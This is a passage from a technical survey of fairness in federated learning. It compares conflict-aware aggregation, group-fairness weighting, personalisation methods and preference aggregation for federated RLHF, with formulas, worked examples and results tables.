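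CRAFT, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, finds the combined update in one calculation. The server first scales each client's update to length 1, giving $u_i$, and then solves

$$\min_g\ \tfrac12\lVert g-\hat g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle u_i,g\rangle=\rho_i\ \text{ for every client } i \text{ in the round}.$$

The target $\rho_i$ is the client's share of the round's data. Since this target is positive, the solution conflicts with no participating client. A model with millions of parameters usually has infinitely many such updates, and CRAFT chooses the one nearest to a reference direction $\hat g$, the previous round's combined update scaled to length 1. It calculates the update separately for each layer, so that a severe conflict in one layer does not suppress useful changes in another.

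*FedPCD*, from October 2026, presents a method that stays closer to FedAvg. Its reference direction is the current round's plain average, and it replaces CRAFT's exact targets with a minimum, $\langle u_i,g\rangle\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small number such as 0.02. If the average already meets the minimum for every client, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server makes the smallest correction that meets the minimum, then rescales the result to the average's original length.

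The next table applies the rules to the same two clients. For easier comparison, all the combined updates have the same length. The last two columns give the inner product of the combined update with each client's own update. A negative value means the step is likely to make that client worse off.

| Rule | Combined update | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2.00, 1.00) | 11.0 | −1.0 |
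| FedFV | (−1.24, 1.86) | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | (−0.65, 2.14) | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| FedPCD, $\tau=0.02$ | (−1.55, 1.61) | 9.4 | 0.07 |

FedPCD does little more than stop the harm to the second client, while CRAFT halves the first client's progress to help the second.

These methods need a direction that helps everyone. The one-parameter example has none between 0 and 1, since any move helps one group and hurts the other. FedFV would cancel both groups' updates and leave the shared value unchanged, whether it was 0.1 or 0.5. FedPCD's requirements would have no solution. CRAFT would use the closest approximation to its targets, which would move the shared value towards the majority in every round until it was close to 0. That is worse for the minority than the plain average, because scaling every update to the same length removes the information that the minority is further from its preferred setting.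 One parameter is an extreme case, but it shows that removing conflicts between updates cannot resolve a real disagreement about what the model should do.

The protection is also limited to the direction of a step. *FedPCD* notes that a step of finite size can still raise a client's loss, and that the method does not guarantee any client's accuracy.

### How the newest methods compare

To test CRAFT, Wang and colleagues compared 14 methods on handwritten characters divided among 1,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The worst-served tenth of clients had 30.5% accuracy with FedAvg and 47.4% with CRAFT, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 70.6%. The older fairness methods did no better than FedAvg, with AFL scoring 30.1% for the worst-served tenth, q-FFL 29.8% and FedFV 24.6%.

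Plain *momentum*, in which the server adds part of its previous steps to the current one, scored 40.8% for the worst-served tenth and 65.5% on average. It has no fairness mechanism, yet it achieved about 60% of CRAFT's gain for the worst-served clients. Much of the apparent unfairness in such experiments may therefore come from slow or unstable training, which hurts clients with unusual data most. This does not explain all of it, because on CIFAR-10's small photographs momentum raised the worst-served tenth's score only from 1.5% to 4.0%, while CRAFT reached 47.9%.

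*FedPCD*, the most recent comparison, tests its new method against FedAvg and nine others on three image datasets, with 100 clients. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 with five clients per round. In the very uneven split, clients had extremely different mixes of classes. FedLF is an earlier method that handles conflicts layer by layer.

| Method | Very uneven split: average | Very uneven split: worst tenth | Milder split: average | Milder split: worst tenth |
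|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1% | 18.7% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| AFL | 26.8% | 7.2% | 64.1% | 54.4% |
| q-FFL | 50.6% | 24.0% | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| FedFV | 61.5% | 33.9% | 76.1% | 66.9% |
| FedLF | 65.6% | 38.6% | 73.7% | 64.2% |
| CRAFT | 65.1% | 32.0% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| FedPCD | 71.9% | 52.9% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset, split and participation rate, and the highest accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients in 17. AFL is designed to protect the worst-served client, but on the very uneven split it left the worst-served tenth with less than half the accuracy they had under FedAvg. This is probably a failure of training rather than of the objective. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, AFL gave the most even results of any method, but its average accuracy never exceeded 14.6%.

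The rankings depend heavily on who runs the experiment. FedFV scored well below FedAvg on handwritten characters in the CRAFT comparison, but well above it throughout the table here. In its own paper, CRAFT had three times FedLF's accuracy for the worst-served tenth on CIFAR-10, but it trailed FedLF on the very uneven split in *FedPCD*. FedPCD's results also come from the best of six values of $\tau$ for each combination, while the other methods had one choice of settings per dataset. The comparison also omits momentum.

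In an experiment that removed parts of FedPCD, its advantage over FedAvg came from its memory of recent clients. The server keeps the latest update from every client that took part in the previous ten rounds and protects those clients as well as the current ones. With ten clients per round on the very uneven split of CIFAR-10, this memory raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients from 29.7%, about the same as FedAvg's 29.9%, to 58.0%. FedFV and FedLF also keep information from absent clients, but CRAFT protects only clients in the current round and otherwise relies on the previous round's direction.

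When ten of 100 clients take part in each round, the current round and ten remembered rounds cover about 69 clients on average. Google's Japanese keyboard model drew 6,500 devices per round from a pool that reached 35.5 million, so eleven rounds would cover at most 0.2% of the pool. The remembered updates, which account for nearly all of FedPCD's benefit, would therefore cover very few phones unless the server kept updates for far longer. Old updates are also a poor guide to what a client needs once the model has changed.

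FedPCD, FedFV and CRAFT face other difficulties on phones. All three require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The main part of CRAFT's computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, so going from 100 to 6,500 clients would multiply it by more than 4,000. *FedPCD* tested only one local pass per round and states that the method's behaviour under longer local training, where client drift is greater, remains unknown.

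In these comparisons, the server could also select any client at any time. When Yang and colleagues simulated realistic phone availability, the benefit of giving more weight to high losses shrank by about two-thirds. Nobody has published a similar test of CRAFT or FedPCD.

### Weights for group fairness

These methods treat each client as a single unit, so they cannot help a group whose members are spread thinly across many hospitals. *FairFed*, by Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, proposes server-side weights for this case. Each client first corrects for bias in its own training data. The server then gives more weight to clients whose local gap between groups is close to the gap in the whole population.

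The gap is the model's true positive rate for the disadvantaged group minus its rate for the advantaged group. If $G$ is the gap across everyone's data and $G_k$ the gap at client $k$, the mismatch is $\Delta_k=|G-G_k|$. With $K$ clients, the weight changes in each round by

$$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\beta\Bigl(\Delta_k-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\Delta_i\Bigr),$$

where $\beta$ controls the size of the change, and the server then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

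Suppose three hospitals start with equal weights, the overall gap is −0.10, and the local gaps are −0.10, 0 and −0.25. With $\beta=1$, the weights become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27. The second hospital's weight falls even though the model treats its two groups equally. The rationale is that the overall gap is best corrected at a hospital with a similar local gap. Clients can calculate all this under secure aggregation, without revealing any single hospital's figures to the server.

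Ezzeldin and colleagues divided a set of census records very unevenly among clients and trained a model to predict income. FedAvg produced a gap of −0.174 between women and men. FairFed reduced it to −0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. On newer census data, with each US state and Puerto Rico as a client, the improvement was much smaller. The gap between non-white and white people went from −0.062 to −0.050, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Local correction without FairFed's weights widened that gap slightly, from −0.062 to −0.066.

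A third test used data from wearable sensors to predict stress among hospital nurses. FairFed almost eliminated a gap of −0.199 between the sexes, but the model's accuracy was 56.7% without FairFed and 55.6% with it, which is too low for either version to be much use on a yes-or-no question.

FairFed would be a poor choice for phones. A phone with one owner has no gap between groups, so the method instead uses the difference between the phone's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Phones with unusually low accuracy would then get less weight, although their owners need them to get more.

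### Which clients gain from a fairer shared model

An overall improvement can leave some participants worse off than if they had trained alone. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, examined this with 20 simulated clients, each holding census data from one US state. They removed records so that ten states had a large income gap between the sexes and the other ten had a large income gap between married and unmarried people. A federation that set out to reduce one of these gaps was therefore addressing the main disparity in only half its clients' data.

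They tested three methods:

- *Reweighing* gives each training example a weight that removes the link between group and outcome. If 10 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men have high incomes, each high-earning woman counts as 2 people and each high-earning man as 0.67, which makes 20 on each side.
- *PUFFLE* adds a penalty for the gap between groups to each client's training objective.
- *FedMinMax* applies the idea behind AFL to demographic groups, giving more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst.

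The measure of fairness was demographic disparity, or how far a model departs from demographic parity. States with a large gap between the sexes consistently had fairer models when the federation targeted that gap than when they trained alone without any correction. When the federation targeted the gap that was not a state's main problem, the main problem often got worse.

The federation compared less favourably with local models that states had corrected for bias themselves. For most states, the corrected local model reduced bias more than the federation did. Only a few, such as Vermont, got a lower disparity from joining under most methods. More states gained in accuracy from joining than in fairness.

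Under PUFFLE, states with a large gap between the sexes benefited more when the federation targeted marital status, and the other ten benefited more when it targeted sex. A shared aim therefore does not by itself explain which states gained. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that the relationship between the two attributes in the data is the reason, but they did not test this. Because they created or enlarged many of the gaps themselves, the number of states that gained or lost is weak evidence about real federations.

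They recommend that an institution train a fair model on its own data before it decides whether to join. Phones hold too little data for this. They also tried training one model for each group of ten states. This reduced disparities on both attributes and only slightly lowered accuracy, but the states had to reveal which biases their data contained.

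## Giving users different models

The methods in the previous section all produce one set of parameters for everybody, so when groups of users disagree about what the model should do, the result is at best a compromise. *Personalisation* gives different models to different clients or clusters of clients. In the two-group example, where 90% of users prefer 0 and 10% prefer 1, no single setting has an average loss below 0.09, but with two settings everyone's loss can be zero. Similarly, a keyboard with a single suggestion slot can show each group the word its members type, which no reweighting of one model could achieve.

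If each client $k$ has its own parameters $v_k$ and keeps its usual weight $p_k$, the objective becomes $\sum_k p_kF_k(v_k)$. The minimum cannot be higher than with one shared model, because the parameters could still be the same for every client. But this assumes that each client's loss is known exactly, whereas a phone has to estimate it from the text its owner has typed. With little text, a separate model may be worse than a shared one. Personalisation methods differ mainly in how much each client's model learns from its own data and how much from everyone else's.

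### Fine-tuning and Ditto

The simplest method is *local fine-tuning*. The server trains a shared model, then each phone trains its copy a little further on its owner's data and keeps the result. Fitting the model to each phone's own data causes client drift during federated training, but here it is useful. In the example, seven steps of size 0.05 move a minority user's setting from the shared value of 0.1 to 0.57, and the loss falls from 0.81 to 0.19.

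Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed a method that limits this movement with an explicit penalty. Client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how strongly it holds the personal model back. With $\lambda=0$ each client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows the personal model approaches the shared one.

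In Ditto's own one-parameter example, the loss is also half a squared distance. The losses in the two-group example are full squared distances, so the matching penalty is $\lambda(v-w)^2$. A minority user then minimises $(v-1)^2+\lambda(v-0.1)^2$, and the solution is

$$v=\frac{1+0.1\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the minority user's setting is 0.55 and the loss is 0.2025, down from 0.81. A majority user's setting moves from 0.1 to 0.05, and the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. Both groups gain, whereas reweighting helped one at the other's expense.

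Ditto doesn't change how the shared model is trained, so phones send the server the same updates as before. A phone can train its personal model alongside the shared one, saving it between rounds, or train it after the shared model is finished. Training it afterwards is more practical for phones, since most take part in few rounds or none.

Li and colleagues tested these options on handwritten characters and photographs of celebrities. The table gives average accuracy across clients, with the standard deviation in brackets.

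| Method | Characters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 80.4% (11 points) | 91.1% (19 points) |
| Own data only | 62.8% (15 points) | 69.2% (27 points) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% (9 points) | 91.2% (18 points) |
| Ditto | 83.6% (10 points) | 91.4% (18 points) |

Training each user's model only on that user's data gave the least accurate and least even results across users. Fine-tuning and Ditto gave slightly more even results than the shared model, but they barely changed the results on the photographs.

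Ditto has a clearer advantage over reweighting when some clients have bad data. When 20% of clients in the character test had randomly wrong labels, accuracy on the remaining clients fell from 80.9% to 63.6% with a method that gives more weight to high losses, but only from 83.4% to 80.2% with Ditto. Reweighting gave the bad clients more influence because their losses were high, while Ditto let the other clients' models differ from the damaged shared model.

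### How far to trust one's own data

Suppose each of a user's $n$ examples is a noisy observation of the setting that suits them, with variance $s^2$. A user who trains alone adopts the average of the examples, which has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$. With Ditto, a minority user's expected loss is

$$0.81\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2+\frac{s^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

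The term with 0.81 is the error from staying close to the majority, and the term with $s^2/n$ is the error from noise. At $\lambda=1$ the total is $0.2025+s^2/(4n)$, so training alone is better than $\lambda=1$ only when $s^2/n$ is below 0.27. Above 2.43, even the unmodified shared model is better than $\lambda=1$.

The best $\lambda$ for a minority user is $(s^2/n)/0.81$, which falls as the user's data grow. The next table gives expected losses for $s^2=27$.

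| Examples | Shared model | Ditto, $\lambda=1$ | Own data only | Ditto, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 5.40 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Users with little data gain least from personalisation. It can remove nearly all of the loss for someone with 500 examples, but only about an eighth of it for someone with five, and even that requires a well-chosen $\lambda$. Personalisation therefore works well for people who are outnumbered but type a lot, and much less well for those who have little weight in the average because they type little.

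The choice of $\lambda$ can also favour the majority. If the server uses one value for everyone, the value that minimises the average loss is $(s^2/n)/0.09$, where 0.09 is the average squared distance between the shared setting and the users' preferred ones. That is nine times the best value for a minority user. With 100 examples each, everyone gets $\lambda=3$, and a minority user's expected loss is 0.47, compared with 0.20 at the best value for that user.

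Letting each client choose its own $\lambda$ avoids this, but choosing it takes data. In the main experiments, clients picked from a few values by testing them on held-out examples. Clients with fewer than four such examples got a fixed value.

### Shared lower layers, private upper ones

A client with fewer parameters to learn needs less data. The lower layers of a neural network turn an input into features, such as the strokes in a letter, and the top layer, or *head*, turns the features into an answer. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedRep, which shares the lower layers and gives each client a private head. In each round, a client first trains its head for ten local passes with the lower layers fixed. It then trains the lower layers for one or five passes and sends only those layers to the server.

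A new user can download the trained lower layers and train only a head. In a simulation with 20 inputs and two underlying features, Collins and colleagues found that a new client needed only two nearly noise-free examples to get an accurate model, compared with about 20 when training from scratch.

This works only if the shared layers contain the features the newcomer needs. If no client in training uses a feature, the data may hold no information about it, and a private head cannot supply it. A rare feature is also harder to learn. In the paper's theorem for linear models, the amount of data that guarantees success grows with the fourth power of $\kappa$, a measure of how unevenly clients use the features. If 90% of clients use only one feature and 10% use only another, and all take part in every round, $\kappa$ is 3. The guarantee then requires 81 times as much data as for two equal groups,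 although less might be enough in practice.

The experiments on real data compared FedRep with fine-tuning only the head of a FedAvg model.

| Data | Own data only | FedAvg | FedAvg, then fine-tuning | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients with 2 of 10 classes each | 89.8% | 42.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 clients with 20 of 100 classes each | 41.3% | 32.0% | 55.4% | 56.1% |
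| Handwritten letters | 60.9% | 51.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.9% | 52.8% | 71.9% | 72.4% |

Fine-tuning came close to FedRep on everything except the letters. In the first row, clients did best without sharing, because telling two classes apart is easy. FedAvg's 42.7% there is lower than a client would score by guessing between its own two classes. Much of the gain from personalisation in such tests may therefore come from learning which classes a client has. A phone would benefit from learning which words its owner uses, but real users rarely differ as sharply as these artificial clients. The figures are also averages across clients, which can hide poor results for a few.

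### Clusters of similar clients

Clients can also train a shared model with others like them. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, describe the rule behind IFCA, a 2020 clustering method that many later ones build on. The server keeps several models. In each round, every client tests all of them on its own data and trains the one with the lowest loss. The server then averages the results within each cluster, so nobody has to assign clients to groups beforehand.

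In the two-group example, suppose IFCA starts with two models at 0.1 and 0.3. Majority users choose 0.1 and minority users choose 0.3, and the models end up at 0 and 1, so each group gets a model that suits it. But if the models start at −1 and 0.2, both groups choose 0.2. That model settles at 0.1, the same as with FedAvg, and nobody uses the other.

Clustering can work well for people with little data, because choosing between two finished models takes less evidence than fitting a new one. With models at 0 and 1, $s^2=27$ and normally distributed noise, a minority user with 25 examples chooses the wrong model 32% of the time. Their expected loss is 0.32, compared with 0.46 for Ditto with the best $\lambda$. But a majority user with 25 examples has the same error rate and so the same expected loss, compared with only 0.01 under the shared model. The server could require stronger evidence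 before moving anyone out of the majority's cluster, but minority users with little data would then tend to stay there.

Small groups can also be outnumbered when the server chooses the clusters. Suppose 60% of users prefer 0, 30% prefer 1 and 10% prefer 2, and the server keeps two models. The server minimises average loss by setting one model to 0 and the other to 1.25. The smallest group then loses 0.56 per user, nine times as much as the middle group.

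### A few models for many users

FedFew, which Guo and colleagues published in March 2026, is the method behind the hospitals' choice of three models. It combines this choice with the best worst case:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m}\ \max_k\ \min_j\ F_k(\theta_j).$$

Each client uses only its lowest loss across the $m$ models, and the server tries to reduce the highest of these losses across clients. FedFew replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. Every client trains all the models but mainly influences the one that suits it best, and clients that no model suits well get more weight.

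The table compares it with the other methods on the skin photographs and digestive-tract images from the earlier comparison. Jain's index is 1 when all clients have equal accuracy.

| Method | Skin: lowest | Skin: average | Skin: Jain's index | Digestive tract: lowest | Digestive tract: average | Digestive tract: Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.5% | 64.7% | 0.945 | 82.2% | 86.0% | 0.999 |
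| Ditto | 52.2% | 69.5% | 0.951 | 80.7% | 92.4% | 0.994 |
| FedRep | 48.0% | 64.4% | 0.938 | 82.9% | 92.7% | 0.995 |
| IFCA | 23.2% | 53.6% | 0.873 | 40.2% | 82.1% | 0.934 |
| FedFew | 55.4% | 69.6% | 0.958 | 83.9% | 92.8% | 0.996 |

Personalisation did not reliably help the worst-served client. Ditto raised the lowest accuracy on the skin photographs but reduced it on the digestive-tract images, and IFCA did badly on both. A shortage of data in small clusters can't fully explain IFCA's result on the skin photographs, because even centres that trained entirely alone had a lowest accuracy of 41.1%. IFCA's all-or-nothing choice of cluster probably made training unstable, as Guo and colleagues argue. Across their eight tests, IFCA's index was below FedAvg's in four, and FedFew's was the highest or tied for highest in seven.

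It is less clear how much of FedFew's improvement over FedAvg comes from having several models. With a single model, it still averaged 91.6% accuracy on the digestive-tract images, keeping about four-fifths of that improvement. On CIFAR-10, the single-model version had the best accuracy of all, 91.3% compared with FedAvg's 61.2%. Some other part of the method or of the testing must account for those gains. The number of models did matter for the worst-served hospital, whose accuracy was 79.5% with one model and 83.9% with three.

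FedFew would be hard to use on phones. In its tests, there were at most 20 clients, all of them took part in every round, and training three models tripled their work. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for large numbers of clients. With $K$ clients and $m$ models, the average shortfall from having too few models is at most $(K-m)/K$ times the largest mismatch between any two clients. With three models, that fraction is 0.85 for 20 clients and 0.999997 for a million.

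### Models assembled from shared parts

WAFFLe, the method with which Hao and colleagues narrowed the gap between their odd-digit and even-digit clients, gives each client its own combination of common building blocks. A layer of client $k$'s network has the weight matrix

$$W_k=A\,D_k\,B,$$

where all clients share $A$ and $B$, and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that switches each block on or off. The choice of blocks never leaves the phone. Training favours using few blocks and reusing those already in circulation, so similar clients tend to share them. If majority and minority clients use different blocks, the majority's updates no longer overwrite what the minority's models need.

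| Data | Majority, FedAvg | Majority, WAFFLe | Minority, FedAvg | Minority, WAFFLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 95.9% | 67.4% | 93.9% |
| Clothing | 89.8% | 88.9% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 68.4% | 16.8% | 55.0% |

On the digits, the minority gained 26 points and the majority lost less than one. WAFFLe also needed 23% fewer parameters than the FedAvg network. However, a client that has never taken part in training has no personal selection of blocks and gets the common ones. The experiment hardly tested this case, because a tenth of clients were drawn in each of 100 rounds and almost every client took part at least once. By contrast, only 24% of available phones took part at least once in the older version of Google's Japanese keyboard system.

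*Personal adapters* apply the same division to language models. Everyone shares the frozen model, and each phone trains its own adapter. A common design, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If $W$ is 2,048 × 2,048, it contains 4.2 million numbers, and thin matrices of 2,048 × 8 and 8 × 2,048 add about 33,000, or 0.8%.

A small adapter is easy to store and less prone to overfitting than a full model. But to train it, the phone still has to run the frozen model and pass errors back through it. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that memory and computing power had become the main limits on training large models on phones. They expected adapters to make it practical to train larger models, but thought those with billions of parameters would still be too large.

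### Personalisation on real phones

Apple's early federated system personalised speech recognition at scale by having phones jointly tune how the recogniser adapted to each owner. Sharing these settings left less to be learned from each owner's data, as sharing layers does in FedRep. But if a server chooses the settings by their average results, the majority regains its influence over how everyone's model adapts, as it does with a common $\lambda$.

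Google's separate keyboard models for each language and country are a form of clustering in which Google defines the clusters beforehand. A new phone's language and country settings determine its cluster, so no typed text is needed.

Neither design requires a phone to train a large model, but the measured gains for Ditto, FedRep, FedFew and WAFFLe come from simulations in which every client could train whatever the method required. To show that personalisation helps minority users in a product, an operator would have to measure how well the model served them before and after it was introduced, and compare the change for them with the change for other users.

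### Does personalisation replace fairness methods?

If every user had a good personal model, it would hardly matter whether the shared one was fair. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (Tharakan and Fischione, 2026) tested personal models with and without a fairness term. The clients were 20 musicians, and the models classified recordings of brain activity into four emotional states. There was no central server, but a penalty kept each musician's model close to their neighbours' models in a network, much as Ditto keeps personal models close to a shared one. The fairness term gave 50% more weight to the highest loss among the musicians.

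Two methods that trained towards a common model scored between 19% and 20% for the worst-served musician, below the 25% expected from guessing. Personal models without the fairness term raised this to 37.4%, and adding the fairness term raised it to 48.1%. Average accuracy also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 80.3%. Personalisation brought the larger gain for the worst-served musician, but the fairness term still helped. One likely reason is that the extra weight makes that musician's own data count for more relative to the neighbours' influence, as a lower $\lambda$ does in Ditto. The test covered only 20 people and one task, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

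The fairness of the shared model matters most to people who have no personal one. New users have no data, so those in the minority start with a model that suits the majority. Some may give up before they have typed enough for fine-tuning to help, which would add to the feedback loop of departures that Hashimoto and colleagues modelled. Owners of weak phones may never get a personal model if training one takes too much memory or time. In the two-group example, a minority user loses 0.81 with the shared model, but only 0.20, ignoring noise, if their phone can run Ditto at $\lambda=1$.

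A fairer shared model helps both. The next table combines Ditto with q-FFL, which moves the shared value from 0.1 to 0.325 when $q=1$.

| Shared value | Majority, no personal model | Majority, Ditto | Minority, no personal model | Minority, Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Minority users gain from the better starting point whether or not they have personal models. Personalisation also reduces a majority user's loss when reweighting moves the shared value, from 0.095 to 0.024. An operator that can personalise most users' models can therefore tilt the shared model towards users whose models it cannot personalise, with less harm to the majority.

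### Groups within a client, and clusters that divide groups

Personalisation adapts a model to a client's average, so when the client is a hospital, the model can still favour the majority of its patients. Suppose a setting of 1 suits 5% of a hospital's patients and a setting of 0 suits the rest. Full fine-tuning on the hospital's data would move the setting from a shared value of 0.1 to 0.05, raising the loss for the 5% from 0.81 to 0.90. If they made up 40% of the patients, fine-tuning would move the setting to 0.4 and cut their loss to 0.36.

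The experimental results in *Friends in Unexpected Places* depend on the local data in a similar way. Yang and colleagues used US census records, with each state and Puerto Rico as a client, and measured local group fairness mainly as demographic parity within each client. None of the personalised methods in this comparison had a fairness term.

- When the task was to predict employment and the groups were men and women, who had similar data, personalisation improved both accuracy and fairness over FedAvg.
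- For the same task with white and non-white people as the groups, fine-tuning improved fairness, but the clustering methods did slightly worse than FedAvg. Most states had few records of non-white people, and dividing the states into clusters left each model with fewer still.
- When the task was to predict income, personalised models treated men and women slightly more equally than FedAvg did, but states that trained alone had the smallest gaps.

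Personalisation alone can therefore improve local group fairness, mainly when greater accuracy also narrows the gap and each model still has enough data about both groups. A supporting theorem shows that clustering can narrow the overall gap in true positive rates, but its assumptions include a single input feature, two clusters and one cluster with a large enough share of the clients.

Clustering can also unintentionally separate people by a sensitive trait. In a test on older census data with five clients, IFCA put the clients with more white people in one cluster and those with more non-white people in the other. Separate models might suit both groups better, but the group with fewer records gets a model trained on less data. A client's cluster also gives some indication of the race of the people in its records.

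Yang and colleagues propose that each client choose its cluster by a weighted sum of its loss and its local fairness gap. They tried this on eight simulated clients, two of which had unusual data. When only the loss counted, those two formed their own cluster. When only the fairness gap counted, they joined four others, and the remaining two formed the second cluster. Different groupings gave the best accuracy and the most equal treatment of groups, so an operator that uses clusters still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

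## Averaging preferences to train language models

A keyboard's next-word model learns from what people type, while a chat assistant also learns from what people say they want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One person may want two sentences where another wants two pages, so combining their ratings raises much the same problem as averaging updates from different users' devices.

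### How a single reward follows the majority

Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. If 90% of raters always choose A and 10% always choose B, the best fit is a difference of $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ between the two rewards, which reproduces the 90% exactly. At this point the reward model still holds an accurate record of how common the minority's preference is.

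The minority loses out in the next step, when the language model is trained to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the fully trained model gives A $9^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. The ratio is 9 to 1 for $\beta=1$ and 81 to 1 for $\beta=0.5$. For $\beta=0.05$, B practically never appears, much as a keyboard with one suggestion slot shows only the majority's choice. At that setting, even a 51% majority would get its answer 69% of the time.

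Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the harm to a group has a lower bound, which rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They also trained reward models on simulated raters from two groups with conflicting tastes. With equal numbers of raters, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group rose only from 66.8% to 71.6%.

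Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that averaging preferences is an unfair procedure, whatever answers it produces. Minority raters can lose influence even when they are perfectly consistent, because the training objective counts comparisons. For Gopinadh and colleagues, a fair procedure keeps distinct preferences separate while the reward is being learned, and corrections after deployment address only the effects of averaging.

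The experiment, which was not federated, used 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Twenty preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model matched 46.9% of the raters' choices. Sorting the raters into three clusters, each with its own reward model, raised this to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

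The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment cannot show that larger groups dominate smaller ones. It does suggest that a single reward model fits conflicting preferences badly, but this evidence is rough because that model did worse than guessing and the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group.

The procedural argument also needs the premise that the group doesn't have to make a single decision. When it does, many people accept a majority vote as fair even though minorities lose. The argument is strong for matters of style, such as answer length, because nobody has to choose one style for everyone. It is weaker where an operator needs one policy, for example on which medical claims the assistant may make.

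### Averaging parameters or averaging rewards

Federated RLHF leaves the preference data with the clients. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that averages parameters, as FedAvg does. Each client trains its own copy of the language model on its own feedback, and the server averages the changes. Client drift and conflicting updates can therefore arise here too.

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) average only the parameters of a model that picks the better of two answers. The server uses this model to label pairs of answers and trains the language model on the labels. In a second version, clients with similar preferences form clusters of equal size, each cluster trains its own model, and the models vote. With three clusters, a group with 10% of the clients makes up at most 30% of any cluster, and even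 if it controlled one, it would have one vote in three.

Averaging the parameters of reward models that disagree can produce a model that does no better than guessing but adapts quickly to each user. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 clients in four groups, which differed over whether answers should be elementary or advanced and whether they should be humorous. With ten clients in each group, the FedAvg reward model was 50.4% accurate. After ten steps of fine-tuning on each client's own data, it was 93.5% accurate. The researchers attribute this to the opposing preferences cancelling out, while the ability to tell the styles apart, which every client needed, survived.

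With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the shared model started at 61.8% accuracy. Ten steps of fine-tuning did not improve this, because the model fit the larger groups' preferences too strongly for so few steps to undo it for the others. Drawing clients evenly from the four groups raised accuracy after fine-tuning to 92.4%. Doubling the federated training to 400 rounds raised plain FedAvg to 90.6%, so in this test the imbalance mostly delayed learning. With 34 real annotators, balanced sampling made much less difference, reaching 64.4% accuracy after 240 steps, compared with 63.0% for FedAvg.

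The other version of federated RLHF averages rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) use it in *APPA*, where each client is a whole group, such as a country:

1. The server's language model answers a batch of questions.
2. The server sends the questions and answers to every group.
3. Each group scores the answers against its own preferences, on its own computers.
4. The groups send back their scores, and the server combines the scores for each answer into one reward.
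5. The server updates the language model to make answers with high rewards more likely, then starts again with new answers.

Only one copy of the language model is trained, so there is no client drift, and the groups need much less computing power. The server also has a score from every group for every answer, so engineers have to choose explicitly how to trade one group's satisfaction against another's, a choice that parameter averaging leaves implicit.

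### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rules take the average of the groups' scores or the lowest score. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a family of rules that includes both. For scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and a number $\alpha$ that the developer sets, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Bigr).$$

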